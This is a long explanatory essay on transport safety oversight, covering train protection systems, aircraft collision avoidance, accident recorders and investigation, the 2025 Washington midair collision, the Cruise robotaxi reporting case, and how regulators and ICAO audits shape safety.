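Only three of the 40 interviewees said they relied on positive train control to handle the train. Yet two crew members expected it to alert them to a temporary speed limit during a planned outage, even though their briefing had covered the outage. People may rely on a safeguard more than they realise, so the interviews don't contradict the Federal Railroad Administration's later warning about overreliance.

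### Britain's cheaper system

In the early 1990s British Rail tested full automatic train protection on two routes. A 1994 estimate put the cost of extending it across the country at about £14 million per death prevented, and the government decided against it. In 1997 a high-speed passenger train with its trial protection equipment switched off passed a red signal at Southall, west of London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people.

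Britain instead adopted the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), and regulations made in 1999 required railways to install it by the end of 2003. In October 1999, before installation was complete, a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and 31 people died.

At selected signals, mainly those protecting junctions, TPWS uses a transmitter between the rails to apply the brakes if a train passes the signal at red. It does not calculate a braking curve. The train still needs room to stop beyond the signal, and with 183 metres available and emergency braking at 1.2 metres per second squared, it can stop from only about 75 km/h. Engineers therefore place a speed trap, made of two more transmitters, before the signal. If the train covers the distance between them in less than about one second, the brakes come on before it reaches the signal.

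TPWS is cheap because the railway needs it only where a mistake would be most dangerous, and the trains need no radio link or map. But nothing checks the train between those places, and the standard version may not stop a very fast train in time. Estimates from around 2000 suggested that TPWS would prevent roughly 70 per cent of the deaths that full protection would. By the end of that decade, the industry estimated that the risk from trains passing red signals had fallen by about 90 per cent since 2001, although better driver training and clearer signals also contributed.

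TPWS cost roughly £500 million. Published estimates put this at around £10 million per death prevented, which is consistent with preventing two deaths a year for 25 years. That was about ten times the value the government then placed on preventing a road death, but far below the rough American figure for PTC. The comparison with PTC is loose, because American railroads had to cover much longer distances with fewer passenger trains. Even so, Britain had most of the benefit by 2003, five years before the United States passed its law. A planner who can't afford full protection soon should consider partial protection at the most dangerous points.

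The cheaper design can also cover places that a more elaborate one misses. Britain fitted TPWS speed traps at many terminal platforms. In May 2025 a light-rail train whose driver was distracted hit the bumper at the end of the track in Norristown, Pennsylvania, injuring ten people. The train's automatic train control did not detect the danger, according to 6abc's *NTSB releases report on SEPTA train crash in Norristown* (2026).

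Neither system works if the crew can disable it without anyone else knowing. In March 2015 the crew of a steam excursion in Wiltshire isolated the safety equipment after it had applied the brakes, and the train later ran past a red signal onto a junction at Wootton Bassett. An express had passed through the junction less than a minute earlier. Switching off train protection should therefore require permission from someone outside the cab and leave a record.

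### Collision avoidance in the air

An aircraft cannot stop and wait, so its protective system has to choose a direction. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which sends a radio query to nearby aircraft. Their transponders reply with their altitude, and TCAS calculates each aircraft's distance from the time its reply takes. Because TCAS doesn't depend on ground radar or satellite positions, it still works if a controller makes a mistake or someone jams GPS. But it cannot detect an aircraft with no working transponder.

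At cruising height, TCAS alerts the pilots to a threat about 48 seconds before the closest approach. At about 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. In most aircraft the pilots then fly the manoeuvre themselves.

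Suppose two airliners approach head-on at the same height, each at 450 knots. Thirty-five seconds before they meet, they are 16 kilometres apart. If one crew takes five seconds to react and then climbs at the usual 1,500 feet a minute, its aircraft gains about 700 feet before the two pass. If the other crew also descends at that rate, the aircraft pass about 1,400 feet apart.

Engineers measure the protection with a risk ratio:

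near-collisions with TCAS ÷ near-collisions without it

Safety studies of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) estimate its risk ratio, which is the number of near-collisions with TCAS divided by the number without it, by simulating very large numbers of encounters. They usually define a near-collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. TCAS can cause near-collisions by moving an aircraft that would have passed safely. If a set of encounters would produce 100 near-collisions without TCAS, and TCAS prevents 85 of those but causes three new ones, the total is 18 and the risk ratio is 0.18.

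The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets maximum ratios for the design, assuming that the pilots of one's own aircraft follow every advisory exactly.

| The other aircraft | Maximum risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Has no TCAS | 0.18 |
| Has TCAS, but its pilots don't follow the advisory | 0.32 |
| Has TCAS, and its pilots follow the advisory | 0.04 |

If both crews follow their advisories, TCAS should prevent at least 96 per cent of collisions. But ICAO allows nearly twice as much risk when one crew ignores TCAS as when one aircraft doesn't have it. The two systems exchange messages to coordinate opposite directions, so a crew that doesn't follow its advisory can fly into the path the other aircraft has just been given.

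### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany, under the control of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service. One controller was handling two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the display that would have warned him of the conflict.

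About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller noticed the danger and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL pilots descended. The Russian co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the crew kept descending. The controller, who could not see the TCAS advisories, repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

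Either instruction would probably have worked alone. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed level and passed about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev. If the controller had said nothing, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. The second safeguard made the outcome worse because nobody had decided which safeguard took priority.

The German investigators blamed the controller's late reaction and the Russian crew's decision to keep descending. They also found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Some guidance required pilots to follow a TCAS advisory, while the Tupolev's flight manual treated the controller's instructions as the main protection and TCAS as an extra.

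Officials had already had a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS climb advisory. Japan asked ICAO to clarify the rule, but ICAO did not make clear until November 2003 that pilots must follow the advisory even if it contradicts the controller. The equipment took much longer to change. Engineers rewrote the TCAS software to reverse its advisories sooner when one crew isn't following them, and European airliners had until December 2015 to install the new version.

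Designers of software that flies an aircraft would have to program which of the two instructions takes priority, and the software would then follow it without delay. A pilot who follows an advisory must radio the controller, who then stops giving that aircraft instructions until the conflict is over. Designers would also have to give an aircraft with nobody on board another way to send that message, and controllers would need to know what it means before the first flight.

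## Recording and investigating what goes wrong

Investigators could reconstruct the Überlingen collision almost second by second because both aircraft carried recorders and the control centre kept its radio and radar data. They published their findings in May 2004, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide.

Investigators depend even more on records when a vehicle is autonomous, because they have no driver to interview. The vehicle's recorders have to survive a crash and resist tampering, and someone has to preserve the logs before newer data overwrite them. The law should require the operator to report accidents, and the investigators should work for neither the operator nor the regulator.

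### What recorders store

Aircraft, ships and trains already carry recorders, but they keep very different amounts of data.

| Recorder | What it stores | How much it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Altitude, speed, heading, control positions, engine settings, autopilot modes | 25 hours |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Pilots' voices, radio, alarms | 2 hours on many airliners, 25 on newer ones |
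| Ship's voyage data recorder | Position, speed, radar picture, bridge and radio sound, rudder and engine orders, alarms | On newer models, 48 hours in a protective capsule and 30 days elsewhere on board |
| US locomotive event recorder | Speed, distance, throttle, brakes, horn, cab signals | 48 hours |

A two-hour cockpit voice recording is often too short. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 over Oregon. The crew landed safely, but nobody cut the power to the voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the whole event.

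Investigators also need to know what messages each party received. On 29 January 2025, a regional jet flying for American Airlines and a US Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, DC, killing all 67 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the controller told the helicopter crew that the jet was "circling" to runway 33, but that word was missing from the message captured by the helicopter's recorder. Later, one of the helicopter pilots pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of an instruction to pass behind the jet. A recording made only in the tower would have suggested that the crew heard both the word "circling" and the full instruction.

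An autonomous system has to record several things that a conventional recorder may leave out.

| Item | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Software version, settings and map data | Which program made the decision, and which other vehicles share it |
| Sensor input | What the system could have detected |
| The system's interpretation | Whether it mistook a person for something else |
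| Operating mode | Whether it was within its operational envelope or in a fallback state |
| Who held control | Whether the system, a remote operator or someone on board was in charge |
| Why control passed | Whether the cause was a request, an override, a fault or a lost link |

Suppose a crewless ship hits a fishing boat at night and its log contains these entries.

| Time | In control | Entry |
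|---|---|---|
| 02:14:05 | System | Classifies a radar contact ahead as a buoy |
| 02:14:35 | System | Reclassifies it as a fishing boat and asks the remote operator to take over |
| 02:14:47 | Remote operator | Accepts control |
| 02:14:52 | Remote operator | Orders 20° of rudder to starboard |
| 02:15:20 | Remote operator | Collision |

The operator had only 33 seconds to act. If the log left out the moment of acceptance, the company could blame the operator for the 12 seconds before it. The raw radar data would let investigators judge whether it was reasonable to interpret the object as a buoy for the first 30 seconds.

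Having to record the reason for a decision can also improve the decision. Until 2023, supervisors in the Washington tower had to log when and why they gave one controller both helicopter and airplane traffic. On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both, although there were enough staff to split the work. The NTSB concluded that dropping the requirement had made supervisors less likely to weigh the risks.

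Storage limits how much sensor input a vehicle can keep. Six cameras, each producing 5 megabits per second, fill about 650 gigabytes in 48 hours, and raw laser data can take up far more. A designer might therefore keep detections and commands for the whole trip, but raw data only around events that the system flags as unusual. But the system can't flag an accident it hasn't noticed, so a remote supervisor or an investigator should also be able to order the vehicle to preserve everything.

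An operator can still edit a log after a crash, even if the recorder has a crash-proof case. One protection is to calculate a short code from each entry and the code before it, so that changing an old entry changes every later code. If the vehicle sends its latest code to an outside body every minute, anyone can detect a rewritten log by recalculating the codes and comparing them with the ones sent. The method cannot detect data that was false when it was recorded, so investigators still need independent evidence, such as a port's radar recordings.

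### Keeping investigation separate from blame

Under the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. People are more likely to admit a mistake to an investigator who isn't building a case against them. In the United States, courts cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although lawyers can use the facts it collects.

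Regulators, prosecutors and courts can run their own inquiries using the same physical records, as the Swiss court's verdicts show. Those inquiries answer an objection that bereaved families may reasonably raise, that this protection lets the people responsible escape. The protection should cover what people say in confidence, and recordings of what the vehicle did should stay available to everyone with a legal claim to them.

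Investigators also need independence from the regulator, because the regulator may have contributed to the accident. The FAA regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control. The first cause the NTSB listed for the Washington collision was the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach. During the investigation, the FAA repeatedly failed to supply information or gave incomplete answers. One air traffic safety specialist would not talk to investigators until her retirement was final. At the public hearing, NTSB staff had to separate FAA managers from their subordinates out of concern that the managers were influencing their answers. An independent investigator also needs the power to demand records and protect witnesses.

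### What confidential reports find and miss

Most dangerous encounters end without a crash, and often only the people involved know about them. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for aviation, and the FAA pays for it. NASA cannot punish anyone, and it removes identifying details before publishing a report. The FAA may not use a report against its author, and it normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Airlines and the FAA run similar programmes for pilots and controllers. The train crews who described failures of positive train control had used a railway version.

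These reports contain details that radar cannot provide. In April 2024, nine months before the Washington collision, an airline pilot described passing about 300 feet above a helicopter while approaching the same airport. Controllers had not warned the pilot, who suggested timing helicopter flights so that they would not pass beneath arriving aircraft. Other reports described one controller handling both helicopters and airplanes, unclear radio messages, helicopters above their permitted height and evasive turns on the approach to runway 33. The NTSB later found similar problems in its investigation.

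The reports are much less useful for counting how often something happens. The table gives yearly averages, calculated from the NTSB's figures, for encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport.

| Source | Type | Period | Events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA near-collision database | Required | 1987–2021 | 0.9 |
| NASA's confidential system | Voluntary | 1988–2024 | 0.9 |
| Controllers' confidential programme | Voluntary | 2011–2023 | 2.1 |
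| Controllers' mandatory reports | Required | 2013–2024 | 8.2 |
| Airline pilots' confidential programme | Voluntary | 2020–2024 | 17.9 |
| TCAS resolution advisories that helicopters triggered, from airliners' recorders | Automatic | 2021–2024 | 20 |
| Within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | Automatic | 2018–2025 | 67 |
| Within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Automatic | 2021–2024 | 4,700 |

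It is fairer to compare the pilots' 18 reports with the 67 radar encounters within 500 feet than with all 4,700. Many of the 4,700 were probably legal, with a pilot who had the other aircraft in sight and was keeping clear of it, so including them would greatly exaggerate the bias. The fairer comparison suggests that pilots reported about a quarter of the very close encounters at best, though this estimate is rough because the periods and definitions differ.

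A legal duty to report did not guarantee more reports. Airline pilots filed more reports under their voluntary programme than controllers did under the mandatory one, perhaps because pilots saw more of the encounters or felt safer reporting them. Research cited by the NTSB suggests that pilots who don't report are put off by the effort, fear the consequences or doubt that anything will change. Some also never notice how close the other aircraft came.

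Confidentiality can also keep useful information from people who need it. Even the NTSB received only summaries of the pilots' and controllers' confidential reports. Radar tracks don't depend on anyone volunteering information, so there is less reason to keep counts based on them secret.

### Washington, 2025: who had the warnings

The jet was approaching runway 33 and the helicopter was flying down the Potomac on Route 4, whose height limit near the airport was 200 feet. They collided at about 278 feet. Even a helicopter flying at the limit over the river's east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path. The FAA could have worked this out from its own charts without collecting any data. Its rules required a yearly review of helicopter routes, but the NTSB found no evidence of documented reviews in the Washington area.

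Several organisations also held data about the risk. One source was ASIAS, a national programme in which more than 250 organisations share safety data. The consultancy MITRE removes identifying details and analyses the data for the FAA.

| Who | What they had | Why it did not lead to action |
|---|---|---|
| Tower controllers | A 2013 near-collision at the same place, and proposals to move the route | They could not change the route themselves, and their managers gave little feedback |
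| FAA air traffic organisation | Radar tracks, automatic risk alerts and controllers' reports | It did not use the tracks to count close encounters or flights above the height limit |
| ASIAS | Airlines' flight data and pilots' reports | It found some risk further from the airport, but its alert data had a gap close to the runway |
| PSA Airlines, which flew the jet | Its own pilots' reports and TCAS data | It had no access to the radar measurements, and shared data arrived months late |
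| US Army | No near-miss reports from the area | It did not monitor flight data for safety or ask the FAA for its data |

The Army's case shows how an absence of reports can be mistaken for safety. Military helicopters made 79 per cent of the helicopter flights near the airport between January 2024 and January 2025. On the section of Route 4 where the collision happened, about half of all flights exceeded the height limit at some point. Yet the brigade's pilots filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the collision. Defense Department policy required the Army to monitor flight data, but an Army official told the hearing that nobody had funded the programme.

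The FAA's automatic system produced 874 alerts about encounters in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, a period that includes the collision, but the FAA's reviewers classified none as a near-collision. They concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule, and a helicopter and a jet could pass dangerously close without breaking one if the helicopter pilot had agreed to keep the jet in sight.

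Controllers had also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on helicopter charts. The FAA refused because its chart specification used the term only for hazards on the ground.

In the FAA's defence, the warnings are much easier to find after the collision. Of 172,518 mandatory reports about the airport's airspace over 11 years, only 90, or about one in 1,900, concerned close calls between helicopters and airplanes. By one common measure, the airport even looked safer than average, with 13.9 TCAS resolution advisories per 10,000 airliner flights against 21.7 nationally. But TCAS does not issue these advisories to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, so the measure could not capture conflicts in the final approach, where the collision happened. The jet's crew received only a general traffic alert about 20 seconds before impact.

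This defence doesn't explain why the FAA failed to act on the controllers' proposals. The controllers had identified the dangerous location years earlier, without needing to search 172,518 reports. Collecting more data would have helped little while nobody with the authority to move the route was required to respond to them.

Data led to action when they reached someone who could use them. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had triggered TCAS advisories. Operators often don't find out, because a helicopter without TCAS gets no alert, and the aircraft that triggered an advisory becomes harder to identify as time passes. When analysts examined 366 advisories near the airport, they could confidently identify the triggering aircraft in only 123.

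The NTSB recommended an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of these encounters and prompt notice to everyone involved. These measures would address access and delay, but someone would still have to respond. A regulator could add a rule that if, for example, more than five encounters within 500 feet occur in a month, a named official has 30 days to change the route or publish reasons for keeping it. The regulator would need to set the threshold carefully, since the radar data contain about 390 encounters a month under the loosest definition in the table.

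### What changed after the collision

The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport two days after the collision and removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. A year later, the FAA said controllers near busy airports nationwide must use radar to keep helicopters and airplanes apart, instead of relying on pilots to see each other.

The FAA also began looking for similar risks elsewhere. At Van Nuys, near Los Angeles, it lowered the height at which aircraft circle the airport by 200 feet to keep them away from jets landing at nearby Burbank. The FAA reports that early data showed fewer TCAS alerts for the Burbank arrivals, though it gives no figures, and it made the change permanent in January 2026. This kind of response had been missing in Washington.

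Congress has moved more slowly. The House bill of April 2026 included sections on close encounters and on notifying the people involved (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). On 7 December negotiators combined it with a Senate bill. Aircraft already required to broadcast their position would also have to receive others' broadcasts by the end of 2031, according to Walsh (2026) in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*. Military aircraft could no longer switch off their broadcasts on routine flights. An expert panel would examine the FAA's safety management, and auditors would check how it oversees the military exemption, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the agreed text.

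### San Francisco, 2023: when the operator has the video

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. According to Cruise, its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet.

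By the next morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Luu's notes on a law firm's investigation for the company. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise's staff planned to show regulators the video and let it "speak for itself". But connection problems repeatedly froze the picture, and OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) adds that the employees did not point out what the regulators had probably missed.

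Cruise also had to report the crash in writing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, explains that the rules required a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise's description left out the dragging. The company gave NHTSA a full copy of the video the same afternoon, but did not correct the description in its next report, ten days after the crash.

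The law firm Cruise hired did not conclude that the company had misled regulators intentionally, but Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to influence the investigation. This discrepancy is a good reason not to rely on an inquiry that the operator commissions, even if its findings are critical of the operator.

California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide. It recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software, according to Newsday. Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine, a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA, and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. Prosecutors can revive the criminal charge if Cruise breaks the terms of a three-year agreement. The fines were small for a company as large as General Motors, so losing the permit was probably the stronger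 penalty.

The case also exposed problems in Cruise's earlier reports. Under its settlement with NHTSA, the company reviewed those reports and amended four of them to add missing details about the driving system. A second NHTSA document describes extra duties lasting at least two years, including reporting how many cars Cruise ran and how far they drove.

Those extra duties applied only to Cruise. When NHTSA amended its general crash-reporting order in June 2025, it gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. More time may make the descriptions more accurate, but the operator still writes them.

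NHTSA had the decisive video of the San Francisco crash within a day, so this is another case in which having data was not enough. A regulator with many reports often uses the written descriptions to decide which videos to watch. It would be safer to require operators to send the raw records of every injury crash directly to independent investigators, who could compare them with the operator's account.

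### Auditing the records before an accident

Before anyone is hurt, a planner can test whether an outsider could use the records alone to reconstruct an accident and name the responsible party. The table applies this test to the two American cases.

| Question | Washington | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Could outsiders get the records without the operator's help? | Mostly; they recovered the recorders, but the FAA withheld some information | No; Cruise supplied the video and the description |
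| Could they tell what each party detected or heard? | Largely, from recordings in the tower and both aircraft | Partly; the software's interpretation came from Cruise |
| Could they tell who was in control? | Yes | Yes; the car was driving itself |
| Could they find the reasons for key decisions? | Partly; nobody had to log why one controller had both jobs | Only with Cruise's help |
| Could they name who was responsible? | Yes; the FAA, the Army, the helicopter crew and the tower team | Yes; Cruise, for the car and for the false report |
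| Did anyone answer for it? | The US government admitted liability in a civil suit in December 2025 | Cruise paid fines and lost its permit |

To run the audit, an independent engineer picks 20 trips at random, making sure that some include a handover or an alarm. The operator provides the records but may not explain them. For each trip, the engineer writes a timeline showing what the vehicle detected, what it did, who was in control and which company or person was legally responsible at each moment. A second engineer then checks the timeline against outside evidence, such as port radar, trackside cameras or another vehicle's recorder.

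The auditors should also follow a few near misses from the first report to the final decision. For each one, they need the recipient's name, the date of the reply and the reason for any refusal. In Washington, auditors doing this could have found the controllers' unanswered proposals years before the collision.

Even if the engineer reconstructs all 20 trips correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The operator should therefore repeat the audit regularly, and after any software update that changes what the vehicle records.

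## Giving a regulator the skill and power to refuse

Unlike an auditor, a regulator can stop a crewless ship from sailing when its logs are useless, if the law allows it and someone on the staff understands the software well enough to defend the decision. That legal power and expertise take years to arrange, so a country has to start before the first application arrives.

### What has to be ready

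A law for autonomous vehicles should give officials the kind of authority that Britain's Board of Trade lacked over railway brakes. They should be able to refuse permits, attach conditions to them, enter premises, and examine software, test results and raw logs. The law should also require applicants to prove their systems are safe. If the regulator had to prove a system was dangerous, officials would have to approve any system they couldn't understand.

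The regulator needs engineers who can question a company's choice of tests and notice when a software update changes something important, but they don't have to be able to build the system. Suppose an agency expects 12 applications a year, each needing 120 days of software review, and has 30 existing permits that each need 20 days a year for updates and inspections. That makes 2,040 days of work a year, or about ten engineers. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* recommends that countries calculate their staffing needs and offer pay and conditions that keep qualified people. Keeping them is hard because government agencies often can't match private salaries, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out.

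An agency funded by fees from successful applicants loses income whenever it refuses an application. A yearly levy on all operators, fixed by law for several years, avoids this problem and protects the agency from sudden budget cuts.

A regulator whose only sanction is to ground a whole fleet will hesitate to use it, because grounding also hurts passengers. Acting early is easier if the regulator can also order a fault corrected, lower a speed limit, shrink the operating area or impose a fine. After the Alaska Airlines blowout in January 2024, the FAA let Boeing keep building the 737 MAX but capped production at 38 a month.

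The regulator should not also be responsible for promoting the industry. Congress removed that duty from the FAA in 1996, after the ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people. The agency remained close to Boeing even so, which suggests that a regulator's independence must also depend on who can overrule its engineers. One safeguard is to require managers who overrule a technical refusal to give written reasons that outside investigators can read.

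### Prescriptive rules, goals and safety cases

The skill a regulator needs depends on how it writes its rules. The table shows three ways to regulate a crewless harbour ferry that has to avoid kayaks.

| Approach | Example | What the regulator's staff must be able to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Carry two radars and a thermal camera of a stated type | Check equipment against a list | The ferry complies but still misses kayaks |
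| Goal-based rule | Detect at least 99 per cent of kayaks at 300 metres, by day and night | Design tests and judge the statistics | The tests are easier than real conditions |
| Safety case | Show that the risk of hitting a kayak is acceptably low | Follow the whole argument and find what it leaves out | A confident document hides weak evidence |

Prescriptive rules need the least expertise to enforce, but somebody has to know in advance which equipment works. Goal-based rules leave the choice of equipment to the company, but the regulator then has to know how much testing is enough. To show a 99 per cent detection rate at 95 per cent confidence, the ferry would have to detect 299 kayaks in a row. The regulator would still have to decide how many of those trials should take place in rain.

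A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The ferry company might claim that the ferry detects kayaks at 300 metres, can stop within 150, and stops by itself if a sensor fails. It would support each claim with trials, calculations or maintenance records. A good reviewer looks for what the claims leave out, such as whether the radar and the camera share a power supply, in which case one fault could disable both.

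Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Safety cases suit new technology because the company has to explain why its own design is safe, but they work badly if nobody challenges them. A Royal Air Force Nimrod had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved.

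A regulator can combine the three approaches. Prescriptive rules suit position messages, recorders and emergency stop controls, which have to work the same way on every vehicle. Goals suit performance that can be tested reliably, such as braking distance. Safety cases are most useful for the new parts of a system, but an agency with nobody able to challenge a safety case would do better to set strict operating limits until it has hired or borrowed someone who can.

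### How ICAO scores national regulators

Aviation has the best data on regulators because ICAO audits them. Under the edition of the audit in use from 2022 to 2024, auditors could ask up to 790 questions, covering eight elements of oversight. The score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is:

satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

The table shows average scores for 159 countries, from ICAO.

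| Element | 2014 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| Agencies, with staff and funding | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| Guidance, tools and safety information | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing and approval | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Continuing inspection | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
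| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

The overall average rose from 62.5 to 68.7, and ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* gives 69 for 2025. Countries have improved much more at writing rules and training staff than at getting known problems fixed. The gap is widest in western and central Africa, where countries average 83 for aviation laws and 36 for resolving safety problems. A planner who checks only whether a country has passed a law would miss this weakness.

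Every question also counts equally toward the score. If 700 questions apply to a country and it fails all ten that concern a new technology, it loses only 1.4 points. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that most affect operational safety.

Countries can easily lose the progress they make. When ICAO audited countries again, scores rose by an average of 21 points in 50 of them and fell by an average of 15 in 39. ICAO credits its audits with the net improvement, but it chooses which countries to audit partly by their progress, so the ones it revisits may not be typical.

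### Do better regulators mean fewer accidents?

ICAO has reported that scores correlate with accident rates, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a safety charity. Independent researchers have found the same pattern. *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (Spence, 2013) found that fatality rates fell as countries' compliance with ICAO standards rose, whatever a country's wealth or the size of its airline industry. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) used negative binomial regression, a method for analysing counts of rare events, and again found a link between compliance and fatalities, but national income and population were also associated with fatality rates.

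In *Contributing Factors in Aircraft Accidents Triggering Fatalities* (2021), Chalayonnawin studied commercial aircraft accidents worldwide from 2014 to 2017. Occurrences were more likely to be fatal on flights to, from or over a country with a low audit score, and a low score also affected the number of deaths and the damage to the aircraft. Poor record-keeping could partly explain this, because if a weak regulator records fatal crashes but misses harmless incidents, a larger share of its recorded occurrences will be fatal. The records are incomplete. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites an ICAO paper showing that only 57 per cent of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report.

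Wealth is the main rival explanation, because rich countries can afford better airports, training and aircraft as well as good regulators. Enomoto and Geisler (2017), in *Culture and Plane Crashes*, compared accident counts in 68 countries from 1970 to 2012. After adjusting for the number of flights, winter weather and a measure of national culture, they estimated that a country with $10,000 more income per person would have had five to seven fewer accidents over that period.

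That estimate is hard to apply to airlines because it includes military transports and corporate jets, and it assumes the same reduction in a country with few flights as in one with millions. Enomoto and Geisler also used income to stand in for the quality of aviation infrastructure. In the countries with data, income had a correlation of only 0.14 with airport investment and 0.05 with maintenance spending.

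Barnett (2013), in *Moving Up*, gives better reason to doubt that wealth alone makes flying safe. He calculated the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen scheduled flight would die in an accident. His "advancing" group combined newly rich places such as Singapore and South Korea with industrialising ones such as Brazil and India. From 2000 to 2007 the two kinds of country had almost identical records, and the group's risk was seven times that of the long-established rich countries. Between 2008 and 2012 the group's risk fell from 1 in 2 million flights to 1 in 6.6 million, which was three times the risk in the rich countries. The risk in the least developed countries stayed high, at about 1 in 600,000.

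So some countries had become rich without becoming safe, and the group's safety then improved faster than national wealth usually grows. Barnett attributes the improvement to better risk management, but he didn't measure the quality of regulators, so his figures don't rule out other causes.

Old aircraft are another possible explanation, since poorer airlines often buy them second-hand. Some countries set age limits, but Hansman (2019), in *Impact of Age on Aircraft Safety*, notes that these range from 10 to 25 years and questions whether they have a valid basis. That study was supported by manufacturers, leasing companies and banks, which have an interest in the answer. Even if older fleets had more accidents, part of the cause could be poor maintenance, which a regulator is supposed to catch. A study that adjusts for fleet age may therefore understate the benefit of good regulation.

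Researchers also have to adjust for traffic. Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, in *Flying safe*, examined airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016. In the raw data, the average country score for the rule of law was 7.5 out of 10 for airlines with accidents and 7.2 for airlines without. But the accidents were concentrated in countries with many more flights. After adjusting for this and for the airlines' finances, they found that stronger law enforcement and better airports were associated with fewer accidents. Their legal measures describe a country's courts and government in general, so the study can't isolate the effect of an aviation regulator.

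Together, the studies make it likely that good oversight prevents accidents, but they don't show how many. A stronger test would check whether accident rates fell in countries whose audit scores rose sharply, and rose in countries whose scores fell sharply. It would need many countries, because crashes are rare in any one of them. If the risk of dying on a flight is 1 in 600,000, a country with 50,000 flights a year would expect the equivalent of one crash with no survivors every 12 years.

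### How the FAA lost track of the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS did so repeatedly while the crew struggled to pull the nose up.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. According to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), until 2004 the agency appointed individual engineers inside each manufacturer, who were paid by the company but reported directly to the FAA. The industry then outgrew the agency's capacity, and the FAA began authorising whole organisations to do the work. It was supposed to supervise them through spot checks, but had little direct contact with the people involved. In 2015, two years before the MAX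 entered service, an inquiry found that FAA inspectors were focusing on minor paperwork errors instead of safety-critical systems. The agency also had no proper method for deciding how many inspectors it needed.

As a result, important facts about MCAS did not reach the officials who needed them. Boeing first designed the software for rare high-speed manoeuvres, in which it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA officials who set pilot training still believed the software worked only at high speed, so they agreed to leave it out of the training requirements.

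Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds, and Boeing didn't tell the FAA. Most airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed, so a reviewer looking for the weakest claim in the safety argument would have had good reason to ask for that test result.

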